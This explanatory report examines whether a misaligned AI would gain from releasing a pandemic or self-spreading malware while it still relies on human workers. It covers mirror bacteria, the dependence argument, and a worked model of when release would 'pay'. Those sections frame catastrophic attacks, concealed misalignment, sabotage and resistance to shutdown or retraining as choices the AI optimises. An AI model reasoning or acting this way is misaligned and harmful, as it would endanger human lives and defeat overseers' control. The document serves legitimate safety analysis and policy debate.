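# Would a misaligned AI gain from releasing a pandemic or self-spreading malware while it depends on human infrastructure?

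## The question, and what counts as a replicator

Some artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers fear that a capable system with the wrong goals could attack the people who control it by releasing something that spreads by itself. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer of September 2026, lists biological weapons and a massive cyberattack on infrastructure among the routes that worry experts. Any AI that took such a route in the near future would be running on chips, electricity and repairs that people supply. The dependence argument is that a pandemic that killed those people, or a malware outbreak that wrecked their networks, might therefore end the AI as well. Whether this gives the AI a reason to hold back is a question about incentives, and one can ask it without asking how anyone would make a pathogen or malware.

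A pathogen that is already spreading needs no orders, supplies or plan. But deciding whether to release one requires some view of what would happen to the releaser over the following months and years, including who would still be running the power stations, how the survivors would respond, and whether anyone could stop the spread if it went too far. An AI could be well equipped to release a pathogen, which may take no foresight, and still be badly equipped to make that decision.

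### Terms

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A human example is a salesman who is paid a bonus for each signature and signs up customers who will never pay, when his employer wanted revenue. The term implies neither malice nor competence, and a misaligned AI could be clumsy or very patient.

A *replicator* is anything that copies itself and spreads without further direction, such as a pathogen or a computer worm. Mint is a harmless example, because once planted in an open flower bed it spreads on its own. A bomb of any size is not a replicator, because it doesn't copy itself.

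A replicator is *indiscriminate* if its releaser cannot choose whom or what it reaches. The gardener chooses where to plant the mint but not where its shoots come up next spring, which may include the neighbor's lawn. Replicators can be more or less indiscriminate. Many diseases infect only one species, but the releaser still cannot choose which members of that species they reach.

This report also distinguishes technical knowledge from strategic knowledge. *Technical knowledge* is knowledge of how things work in a field such as biology or computing. *Strategic knowledge* is knowledge of one's own situation, of other agents and of how they will respond. A locksmith may be able to open every door in town without knowing what a burglar also needs to know: when the owners are away, whether the neighbours will call the police, and whom the police will suspect. Similarly, an AI could in principle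 know a great deal of virology but have no usable understanding of who keeps its own data centre running, or of what those people would do in an epidemic.

### What a large AI model runs on

A large AI model is a very big file of numbers. It does nothing until specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), run calculations on those numbers. The chips sit by the thousand in data centres, which also hold storage, network equipment and power supplies. This equipment draws electricity from an outside grid and turns almost all of it into heat, so the building needs fans, pumps and often water to remove the heat. All of this equipment breaks from time to time, so the data centre also needs spare parts. Copying itself to a second data centre protects a model against a fire in the first, but not against the loss of the grid or of the factories that make the parts.

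Each of these items depends on people. Technicians replace failed machines, operators run the power stations, crews repair the lines, drivers deliver fuel and components, and workers in other countries manufacture the replacements. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future course of AI, describes the production of advanced GPUs as one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key firms at each step and the steps scattered across the world. Much of the skill involved is tacit knowledge that engineers pass on by apprenticeship rather than in writing, and outside organisations have found it hard to copy. AI Impacts also estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years, so even hardware that survived a catastrophe undamaged would wear out. The workers must also eat, stay healthy, and feel safe enough to come to work.

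### What each replicator would damage first

Replicators differ considerably in what they attack and in how the damage can reach the AI, although the dependence argument is often framed in terms of killing everyone.

| Replicator | Does it exist? | What it would damage first | How the damage would reach the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogen | Yes | Workers | Through people: fewer hands for power stations, repairs and chip factories |
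| Self-spreading malware | Yes | The AI's own computers, and other computers such as those that run the grid | Directly |
| Organisms that attack crops and ecosystems | Crop diseases do; mirror bacteria are hypothetical | The workers' food | Through people, by way of hunger; mirror bacteria might infect the workers too |
| Machines that build copies of themselves from raw materials | No | Everything, since they would compete for land, materials and energy | Directly and through people |

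If an AI released an indiscriminate worm, the worm would spread among the kind of computers that store and run the AI, and could make them fail within hours. A pathogen cannot infect computers, so the data centre would keep running at first. Trouble would come later, as operators and repair crews fell ill, died or stayed at home.

A pathogen would take longer than malware to harm the AI that released it, but it isn't necessarily the safer choice, because the harm may be much harder to repair. Engineers who survive a malware outbreak can rebuild machines and restore data from backups, whereas a pathogen could kill the engineers needed for repairs. Crop failure would take even longer to affect the AI, and an AI that considered only its own hardware would overlook it, because only the people who maintain that hardware need food.

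Self-copying machines could consume the AI's surroundings along with everyone else's, but they are also the only entry in the table that might do the workers' jobs. AI Impacts touches on this when it discusses von Neumann probes, hypothetical spacecraft that build copies of themselves. Asking an AI to design one would test whether it can recreate itself, and AI Impacts calls the request obviously dangerous.

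### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria have drawn the gravest recent warnings of any organisms that could attack crops and ecosystems. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and RNA and left-handed ones for proteins. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life, because it moves in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once, but a laboratory might one day make one.

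In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that the immune defences of people, animals and plants depend heavily on the handedness of molecules and might largely fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail as well. The group could not rule out a mirror bacterium that invaded many ecosystems and caused lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Drugs and resistant crops could protect only part of what was at risk, since nobody could deploy them across the whole living world. Most of the group had started out sceptical, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. They put the capability at least a decade away, called their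 analysis "necessarily uncertain", and recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence of their safety emerged.

Not every biologist accepts the warning about mirror bacteria. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* quotes Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, who expects mirror bacteria to be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and to survive poorly. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported another objection from a Dr. Perrin, who thought the warning included too little about the immune system's capacity to respond and the many drugs that could reduce the danger.

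The point about drugs looks weak at present. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) expects only a few existing antibiotics to work, because most are specific to one handedness, and Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports computer simulations that suggest the same. The point about immunity is more open. Ireland describes the evidence for immune evasion as less certain, and quotes a biosecurity expert, Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who wants laboratories to check it next and thinks they could do so without getting any closer to making a mirror organism. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* acknowledges that many of the risks are extrapolations that nobody could confirm without making the organism. The worst case is best treated as a possibility that well-qualified people have tried to rule out and could not.

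Institutions have mostly sided with the warning. WHO said in February 2026 that nobody had reported a reproducing mirror organism, but that one could threaten agriculture and the food supply, among other things. *Mirror Life*, a brief published on 9 March 2026 by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has asked for a precautionary moratorium. In the United States, *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy*, issued in July 2026 by ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, classifies the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and bars federal money for it. The Straits Times notes that no binding global ban exists and that many of the funding rules do not cover private work.

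Estimates of the timing have changed little. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) puts mirror life ten to thirty years away. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that AI may speed up progress. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in a January 2026 essay cited by the Straits Times that a model more powerful than any in existence could shorten the wait considerably.

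Anyone who released mirror bacteria would have little control over them, which matters to an AI that needs workers. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warn that some actors might pursue mirror life because they assume it could serve as a controllable weapon, and that containment might become impossible from the first successful experiment onward. They are writing about human actors, but an AI could make the same mistake. If it wanted to break human resistance while keeping the power stations staffed, it could not limit the damage to the level it wanted or stop the spread.

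### Could it, would it, and would it gain?

Public argument about AI catastrophe tends to conflate three questions. The first is whether an AI could cause one, which depends on skill, materials and access. The second is whether it would want to, which depends on its goals. The third, and the subject of this report, is whether its goals, whatever they are, would fare better if it released a pandemic or self-spreading malware than if it held back.

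Axios addresses the first two questions, capability and intent, for present systems. It cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control, and it reports general agreement among experts that Claude, Grok and ChatGPT are not plotting to end the world. It also mentions recent cases of AI agents that acted autonomously and maliciously, so neither answer should reassure anyone for long. Neither answer establishes whether an AI would gain from a release. An AI could stand to gain from releasing a pathogen and have no wish to do it, or it could be able and willing to release one and still lose by it because the outbreak damaged infrastructure it depended on.

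Estimates of "p(doom)", a person's best guess at the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, do not help either. Axios lists estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 25% from Amodei, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says that anyone giving such numbers is making a wild guess. Each estimate combines capability, motive and outcome in one number. Some people count only extinction as doom, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. The feared causes include people misusing AI as well as AI acting for itself. Someone could consistently hold a very high p(doom) and also believe that a pandemic would be ruinous for any AI that released one before robots could staff the power stations.

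Whether an AI would gain from a release bears on its motive in one respect. If a release would ruin the AI, it would be deterred only if it could work this out and had goals that its ruin would frustrate. Working this out takes strategic knowledge, and the AI would also have to weigh the risk of waiting, since its developers may discover that it is misaligned and shut it down.

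## The argument from dependence and the replies to it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI might look like everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. Jeffrey Heninger replied in a May 2023 post for AI Impacts that this shows how people could lose such a conflict, but not that the AI would win. He wrote that killing all humans "is suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as a whole), because nobody would be left to run the power plants or make new chips, and the AI would stop too.

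*The AI apocalypse myth*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes the same argument more bluntly. It calls the relation between AIs and people a lopsided symbiosis, since people can live without AIs. It compares an AI that exterminated humanity to people who decided to eradicate the mitochondria that supply their cells with energy. Both posts drew critical comments that are often more careful than the posts themselves.

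Neither post numbers its premises, but the argument needs five:

1. The AI has goals that reach far into the future.
2. It can achieve those goals only if it survives.
3. It can survive only if people go on working in the power stations, repair crews and factories that it relies on.
4. It knows this.
5. It cannot replace those workers before its power or its hardware gives out.

If all five hold, an AI that released a replicator and so lost its workers or their infrastructure would defeat its own goals. If any one fails, a release might not harm the AI's goals, or the AI might not realize that it would.

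### Long-term goals

An AI that cared only about the next hour would have no reason to care what happened to its power supply next year. Heninger accepts this in the AI Impacts post and says he is not sure that a transformative AI would have long-term goals at all. But he argues that an AI without them would also have less reason to attack anyone. The usual explanation of why an AI might seek power is *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to want the same intermediate things, such as survival and resources, because these help with almost any goal. This pressure is much weaker on an AI with only short-term goals.

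This is a good answer when the AI wants power, but a short task can also give an AI a reason to cause harm. Suppose an AI wants only a high score on a test that ends today, and a malware outbreak would raise the score. It does not care whether the grid is working next month, so its dependence on the grid gives it no reason to stop. Even a brief lapse by such an AI could cause large-scale harm, because a replicator spreads without the months of attention that other large campaigns require.

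*The AI apocalypse myth* is less convincing when it states that most popular AIs have the goals "learn" and "grow" and therefore want to survive. Developers do not train them to pursue those goals. They train a language model to predict text, and then reward the answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Nobody can yet say with confidence what goals this produces, and a chatbot that claims to prefer existing may be repeating the kind of thing people write. The claim that a future misaligned AI would have long-term goals is an assumption, but people who fear a deliberate AI takeover usually make it too.

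### Goals that do not require survival

The dependence argument has force only against an AI that wants to make or maintain something, because that AI needs to keep operating or have something else take over. An AI that wanted to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, for example, would need somebody to run the machines. An AI that wants to prevent something people do could be satisfied by their absence, and it would not need to outlast them even if it cared about the distant future. If it wanted nobody ever to hunt whales again, everyone's death would achieve this permanently, and the AI would lose nothing by shutting down a week later.

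An AI might also be indifferent to its own fate as long as a copy or a successor with the same goals carried on. But its goals would mostly still depend on human workers. A copy running elsewhere would need them as well, and a pandemic would reach them too. A copy could sit on an unpowered disk for years, but then the AI would be counting on the survivors of a disaster to find the disk and decide to switch it on. A successor that needed no workers would solve the problem, but under the fifth premise the AI cannot build one in time.

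Some people kill others and then themselves, and Heninger grants that an AI might do the same, but he considers this a smaller problem than beings that kill to increase their power. A commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, the LessWrong copy of his post, is less sure, and says that an AI with no appetite for expansion might be suicidal, vicious or just random. *The AI apocalypse myth* argues that only suicidal AIs would take this path, and that they would face the majority of AIs as well as all of humanity. A majority helps less against a pandemic or self-spreading malware than against an army, because the defenders would have to stop an outbreak that was already spreading, and the attacker might need to succeed only once. We don't know how common such goals would be among misaligned AIs, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on their being rare.

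### Does survival require people?

None of the critics seriously disputes that today's AIs depend on human labour, but they object to treating this dependence as permanent. One reader of *The AI apocalypse myth* says the post makes a plain logical mistake when it infers that AI could not do without people from the fact that people currently support it. Another compares the situation with Uber, which needed human drivers to make money but tried to develop driverless cars anyway, while the drivers kept working for it.

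The premise also leaves open how many people an AI would need, though it is certainly fewer than eight billion. One commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* expects that the route to self-sufficiency that takes a greedy AI the least time and resources would involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations, and suggests that an AI might force a fraction of today's population to do the necessary work. Heninger replies that people with the relevant skills are scattered across the world, and that getting them all to cooperate looks much harder than persuading a small, selected group. Even if an AI managed it, the result would hardly be reassuring, since a future in which people survive as slaves or livestock is still an existential catastrophe, as a reader of *The AI apocalypse myth* points out.

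An AI that planned to keep a workforce would have a particular reason to avoid pathogens, which kill indiscriminately. It could hope that a pandemic would break down organised resistance and leave enough skilled people alive, but it could not make the pandemic spare the workers it needed, such as turbine operators.

How much a misaligned AI would gain by killing most people depends on how strong it is. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks that killing most humans might be the easiest way to prevail in a conflict. The commenter finds this especially plausible for a weak AI, which might have no gentler way to make sure that people were not a threat. A very powerful AI could keep people from troubling it using less than a trillionth of its resources. But a weak AI is also likely to have the greatest need for people to run its power stations. The AIs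 with the strongest reason to attack would therefore tend to have the most to lose, and the argument alone doesn't show which consideration is larger.

### What the AI has to know

The fourth premise requires the AI to understand its dependence on people. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines two relevant properties. A system has *agentic planning* if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has *strategic awareness* if those models give a reasonably accurate picture of the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. Carlsmith is concerned with systems that have both properties and advanced capability in fields such as research, engineering and persuasion. He argues that such systems will tend to seek power whatever their objectives are, because power helps achieve them.

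Strategic awareness, which is close to what the first section called strategic knowledge, gives an AI both a motive to seize control and a reason to be careful with the workers it depends on. An AI that understands why control of a power station would be useful must also understand that it runs on electricity itself. It can then easily see that it needs the people who operate the station.

A system with only technical knowledge has no idea of a position it could improve or of upkeep it could lose. It would therefore have no ambition to serve by releasing a pandemic or malware, and it would not hold back because it depends on human infrastructure.

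| What the AI understands | Would ambition draw it to a release? | Would dependence restrain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Only a technical field | No | No |
| That power would serve its goals, but not who keeps it running | Possibly | No |
| That power would serve its goals, and who keeps it running | Possibly | Yes, while it needs the workers |

The half-informed AI in the middle row is the most worrying of the three. A commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* describes such a case and calls it "nuclear meltdown", as opposed to nuclear war. The scenario builds on ChaosGPT, a 2023 stunt in which somebody told a language-model agent to destroy humanity. A more capable successor takes on the same role without thinking through the consequences, and hacks or talks its way into control of a large share of the world's computing, communications and power, with dire results for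 people. Later the AI needs maintenance and tries to contact the right technicians, but nobody is there to answer and the phones no longer work, so the AI eventually fails too. The commenter suspects that a system strong enough to do great harm, but too weak to avoid harming itself, might arrive sooner than the systems in more familiar scenarios.

Another commenter on the same post doubts that so capable an AI could make such an obvious mistake, because an entity able to kill everyone in an instant would have secured its independence first. But the commenter adds that AIs have so far failed in very inhuman ways while being superhuman at narrow tasks. The doubt is reasonable for an attack that requires broad competence from start to finish, such as a long military campaign. It is weaker for a replicator, which lets an AI do damage out of proportion to its understanding. *The AI apocalypse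 myth* also suggests, in what it labels speculation, that the most dangerous period will be when AIs are roughly as intelligent as people, because less intelligent beings are more likely to decide irrationally.

A language model trained on public text has almost certainly learned that people run power stations, and it may well have learned the dependence argument itself. But it might not use that knowledge when making a plan, because an agent following a narrow instruction may never consider what keeps it running. It would also have to estimate how many operators would still come to work in an epidemic and how long the equipment would last without them, and human experts find such estimates hard. An AI that wrongly concluded that it could cope would be no more restrained than one that had never considered the matter.

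### Keeping AI to science

Some safety researchers have proposed withholding strategic knowledge from AI systems. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, gave the name "STEM AI" to a system that works only on science, engineering and mathematics and never learns to think about people. *Thoughts on Human Models*, written in early 2019 by Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already made a broader case for caution about human models. Kumar and Garrabrant used the term to mean models that an AI learns from people's expressed values or behaviour, as well as models that imitate human thinking. They wanted the field to put more effort into designs that work without such models, alongside designs that use them, and acknowledged that avoiding them would be difficult.

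The main benefit of keeping an AI ignorant of people is that deceiving them takes some understanding of them. A system that has never learned much about human beings is unlikely to trick someone into starting a war. The main drawback is that an AI tends to learn about the people who judge its work, so developers who wanted to keep it ignorant would have to give up some supervision that might have made it safer.

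Such a system would belong in the top row of the table, and its dependence on human infrastructure would do nothing to prevent an accident. Suppose engineers asked it for the fastest way to install a repair on every computer in a large company. A program that copied itself from machine to machine might look like an excellent answer. The system would have no reason to care if the program spread elsewhere, even to the machines running the system itself. The only safeguard would be the people who examined the proposal before anyone used it.

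Responders would still be better off after an accident of this sort than after a deliberate attack. Carlsmith contrasts contamination from a nuclear meltdown, which is hard to clean up, with damage from a power-seeking agent, which would also work to undermine the clean-up. An outbreak caused by a system without strategic knowledge could be terrible, but no planner would be obstructing the people trying to contain it.

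Withholding strategic knowledge from an AI protects much less against misuse. A person who wanted to start an outbreak would already have a motive and a view of the consequences, and would need only technical help. The AI's need for electricity would not deter that person, who may be reckless or expect to survive. A system that knew nothing about people would also be less able to recognize suspicious requests, so developers would have to rely on controlling who could use it and which questions it would answer.

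Teaching the system more about its situation would also carry a risk. To make it avoid losing its power supply, developers would have to teach it that the supply matters to its goals. It could then infer that it would do better to control the supply itself.

### Replacing the workers in time

An AI would stop needing human workers if it became self-sufficient. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who introduced the term, describes AI systems that could maintain and repair their power plants and other equipment and keep expanding even if a plague killed everyone. In the AI Impacts post, Heninger argues that an AI could not be confident of having reached this point without testing the whole supply chain, though he does not claim that AI could never reach it. Robots with human-level dexterity would reduce the risk dramatically, but most people have that dexterity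 and still cannot make a semiconductor. An AI that killed everyone before learning the necessary trades would be risking its future on skills it had never tried.

Critics reply that the AI doesn't need chip factories when it acts, only confidence that it can build them later. Many tasks could wait for a while. If nearly every other user of electricity had disappeared, power plants would need refuelling much less often, and the AI could take over people's stocks of energy and materials. It would then weigh the risk that its equipment might give out before it could build what it needs against the risk that, if it waited, people might shut it down or somebody might launch another misaligned AI that takes control.

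This reply weakens the argument more than any other, because it treats acting before self-sufficiency as a risk the AI might accept, rather than treating self-sufficiency as a condition it must meet. Heninger calls killing everyone without guaranteed self-sufficiency an unacceptable risk to the AI's future. But whether a risk is acceptable depends on the alternatives, and waiting is also risky. *But why would the AI kill us?* notes that humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a real threat to the first. An AI with a 70% chance of surviving a release would be foolish to attempt one if it could wait safely, but the choice would be less clear if it expected its developers to retrain it next month.

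The discussion that followed Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay about sudden jumps in AI capability, includes a thought experiment about how confident an AI could be of rebuilding after a catastrophe. In it, everyone on Earth dies, leaving one AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on a chip connected to a solar panel and remotely operates two robots. Each time the robots scavenge another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself, and the robots can also build more robots from salvaged parts. An opponent had objected that power generators would break down within weeks or months. Once he understood that this AI did not use the grid, he agreed that it could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

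The example shows that an AI might not need to preserve all of today's industry. But it assumes that the AI already has robots that can do skilled manual work, its own power source and a chip that can run a mind of that quality. The largest models run on thousands of chips, and an AI in an ordinary data centre with no robots could not begin to rebuild. The release would also have to leave intact whatever the AI needed to salvage, which a pathogen might do but an indiscriminate worm might not.

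A commenter on the AI Impacts post complains that it makes no effort to think from the AI's perspective and so overlooks partial remedies. The commenter suggests imagining a person with the influence that AIs may realistically have in a decade or two, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what that person could do to help an AI keep running without people. Such an officer could approve a larger stock of spare parts, more backup power, or an investment in robots, and each would look like ordinary prudence. None of these would make an AI self-sufficient, but each would lengthen the time it could manage alone. The commenter agrees with Heninger that the AI would need people for more than zero days, and thinks the interesting question is how many.

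Heninger also argues that people could see an AI practising. It may be very difficult to find out whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, but it is much easier to find out whether it is manufacturing semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid. An AI that followed his advice and tested every skill first would therefore give people a warning.

The practice serves as a warning only if people find it suspicious. In Luisa Rodriguez's summary of a podcast interview, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects people to build the robot economy themselves, because whoever does so first will gain enormous economic and military advantages. Superintelligent AIs might coach unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. In that case, an AI would acquire the missing skills in public, on its owners' instructions, and investors would welcome the practice. Heninger's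 defence works best in the near future, while an AI running its own chip factory would still be new and alarming.

Writers also disagree about whether an AI could learn the skills it would need in time. One reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* finds it nearly unbelievable that any human craft knowledge could stay out of reach of a future AI with senses and hands as good as ours. That may be right in the long run, but the AI would have to recover the knowledge before its existing hardware failed. *The AI apocalypse myth* expects robotics in general to progress slowly. It points out that today's fully automated factories work in highly controlled surroundings, and that heavy machinery cannot improve as fast as software. A critic replies by asking what happens after thirty years, if it takes that long.

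### A reason against release now

*The AI apocalypse myth* concedes that AIs will one day no longer need people, just as a child becomes independent of its parents, and predicts that they will then be compassionate. That may be true, but it is a separate argument about what AIs will value and does not rely on dependence. *But why would the AI kill us?* offers a less comforting comparison, to horses. Their number fell dramatically once people had cars, and those that remain are mostly there because some people are fond of them.

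If the dependence argument's five premises hold, a misaligned AI has a reason not to release a pandemic or self-spreading malware for as long as it needs human workers. It also has a reason to end that need as soon as it can. Until then, the AI has to weigh its reason to hold off against the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it will be shut down, retrained or overtaken by a rival if it waits. If the hazard rate is high enough, an early release could be worth the gamble even for an AI that fully understood its dependence.

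## A worked model of when release would pay

An AI that still needs human workers becomes less dependent on them as it learns to run more robots and power stations, but someone may stop it while it waits. A small model can illustrate this tradeoff. Its inputs are invented, and it does not predict dates.

Let h be the yearly hazard rate while the AI waits. The chance that the AI is still free to act after t years is e^(−ht). At h = 0.2 a year, that is about 82% after one year and 37% after five. Let S(t) be the chance that the AI could sustain itself without people if it released a replicator at time t. The value to the AI of acting at time t is

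V(t) = e^(−ht) × S(t)

on a scale where 1 means that it is certain to survive and go on pursuing its goals, and 0 that it is certain to fail. S describes the AI's prospects only. A release at S = 0.02 could kill as many people as a release at S = 1.

### When to stop waiting

A fruit grower with thieves in the district has a similar problem. The pears gain weight every week, but every week somebody may steal the crop. The grower should leave them on the tree while the percentage gain from another week is larger than the percentage chance of losing them. For the AI, the proportional gain per year is S'(t)/S(t), where S'(t) is the yearly increase in S, and the proportional loss is h. So the rule is to keep waiting while

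S'(t)/S(t) > h.

Calculus gives the same answer, because V'(t) = e^(−ht) × [S'(t) − hS(t)] is positive exactly when, under the rule, the AI should wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* derives a similar rule for people deciding when to build a superintelligent system.

Suppose that S(t) = 0.02 + 0.098t, so that the AI has a 2% chance today and reaches certainty in ten years.

| Hazard rate h (per year) | Best time to act | S at that time | Chance of lasting that long | Value |
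|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 years | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 years | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 years | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 years | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.8 years | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 5 | At once | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

At h = 0.2, acting at once is worth only 0.02, and waiting the full ten years for certainty is worth 0.14. The best plan is to wait for part of that time and act while the AI is still slightly more likely than not to ruin itself. This is the AI's best option if it has no better use for its time, although Heninger called such a gamble unacceptable. Acting at once is best only if h exceeds 0.098/0.02 = 4.9 a year, which is an expected remaining life of about two and a half months.

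Published arguments for a patient AI fit the upper rows. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI which feared being switched off for tampering with its rewards would have to wait, hiding its intentions, until it had a workable takeover plan. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, imagines an AI waiting much longer while it gathers resources and influence. Such a long wait makes sense only if the AI itself is in little danger. If S rose at a constant rate from 0.02 to 1 over forty years, the AI would wait the full forty years only if h stayed below about 0.025 a year.

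In the model in Saklakov (2026), *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, an attempt to seize control always succeeds, at a fixed one-off cost. Waiting can't improve the odds, so the AI should act immediately or never. An AI that values reward in each time step at 99% of reward in the step before, and faces a 1% chance of shutdown per step, should act if the cost is below about 49 steps' worth of reward. If it values each step at 90% of the one before and faces a 10% chance of shutdown, the limit is about 3.7 steps' worth. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complicated if the odds improved with waiting. They do improve for an AI that depends on human workers, so the model is a poor guide to when such an AI would act.

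The waiting rule can fail because it uses only the present growth rate of S. If S stayed at 0.02 for eight years and then jumped to 1 when capable robots arrived, an AI following the rule would act now, since S isn't growing. But waiting for the jump would be worth more as long as h stayed below about 0.49 a year. The AI therefore has to compare acting now with acting at each later date, unless the proportional growth rate of S only declines, as it does when S rises in a straight line.

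### The value of never releasing

So far the AI has been choosing only between release dates, but it could also never release anything. That option has some value w on the same scale, and the AI gains from release only if the largest value of V exceeds w. At h = 0.2, any w above 0.19 is enough to deter it, and at h = 1 a w of 0.05 is enough. At h = 0.05, people would have to offer the AI a future worth more than 0.61. So a weak, closely watched AI is the easiest to deter, although it is also the one with reason to release early.

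Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* builds a proposal on this. It concerns AIs that hide their misalignment and sabotage safety work but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. These AIs should expect more capable successors to make them obsolete. Developers would offer such an AI a donation to a foundation that furthers its interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, report security holes and stop its sabotage.

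This kind of trade is one way to raise w. How much it helps depends partly on what the AI wants. An AI that cares about its own modest well-being, or about animal welfare, might get most of what it wants from a deal, while one that wants as many paperclips as possible would consider anything short of control nearly worthless. Salib and Goldstein (2026) think that present law keeps w low for AIs in general. They argue that people and AIs are probably trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though both would lose heavily from the conflict. They propose letting AIs make contracts and hold property.

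An AI could also raise w by gaining influence lawfully, for example by earning money or persuading people that its aims are good. Persuasion has an unusual advantage, because people who come to share the AI's aims may keep pursuing them after it is switched off. The AI could also grow where nobody objects. If its owners build robot factories for profit, S and w will rise together.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives a reason to expect trade to become a weaker incentive just when it matters most. In its bargaining model, the AI's independence runs from 0, when the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, when people add nothing to its output. An AI that doesn't care about people gains from their cooperation only the output it couldn't produce alone, so the most it will give them in return shrinks to nothing as its independence approaches 1.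 Independence isn't the same quantity as S, but robots and automated factories would raise both, so the part of w that comes from trade would fall as S rose.

A deal that deters an AI today may therefore fail later. An AI with h = 0.2 and w = 0.3 today prefers never to release, because its best plan for a release is worth only 0.19. If it is still running after 4.8 years, a release is worth 0.49, and it will hold back only if w has also risen or a commitment binds it to the deal. Mohseni recommends building such commitments while people can still halt the AI's progress, because a later deal would reflect its greater power.

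Mohseni also considers Matthew Barnett's argument that an AI which no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. He accepts this if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, but not if it wants the same land, energy and materials as they do.

The AI must also believe that the offer will be honored, and Redwood Research regards making credible promises as the main obstacle. Opening negotiations is also risky for the AI, because it may reveal that the AI is misaligned. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests instructing even an aligned AI to negotiate as if it were misaligned, so that its answers would reveal less about whether it is. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that experts disagree about whether such deals are worth considering.

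### Replacement and rivals

A constant h describes replacement poorly, because replacement is often scheduled. Suppose h is only 0.05, but the AI knows that its developers will retire it in a year. Its best plan is to act just before then, with S at about 0.12, and the value of its best plan falls from 0.61 to 0.11. *Can the AI afford to wait?* predicts that such pressure will lead to takeover attempts by earlier and less capable AIs than people would otherwise expect. The model supports the prediction about timing, but an AI whose best plan is worth only 0.11 is also fairly easy to dissuade by offering it something in return.

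Replacement would matter less if the newer model carried on some of the old one's work. Suppose all of the hazard at h = 0.2 comes from replacement, and a successor would achieve a quarter as much for the old model's goals as a successful release would. The AI then loses only the difference when its developers replace it, and it should wait while S'/(S − 0.25) exceeds h. The best time for release moves from 4.8 to 7.3 years. Redwood Research doubts that misaligned AIs could usually count on a successor in this way. An AI that cares about itself gets nothing from a successor, and if training produces more or less random goals from a wide range, two generations will seldom share them. The older model could try to shape its successor's goals, but it would have to do so covertly, and its developers had failed to give the older model the goals they wanted even though they could work openly.

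Rivals make h grow. If h starts at 0.05 a year and rises by 0.05 each year as more capable systems appear, the best time drops from ten years to about 3.9, at which point S is 0.40. An AI that considered only today's hazard would wait far too long. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) offers a human precedent, the hypothesis that Germany's fear of Russia's rising power was a major cause of the First World War. Russia could not credibly commit not to expand, and AIs that distrusted each other could be in the same position.

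But rivals can also protect people. Any rival that still depends on human workers would be harmed by someone else's pandemic, so it has its own reason to detect and prevent one. A rival that survived the release would also compete for whatever was left. If the releaser had only an even chance of winning, every value in the table would halve, and w would more often be the better choice.

### Mistakes about S

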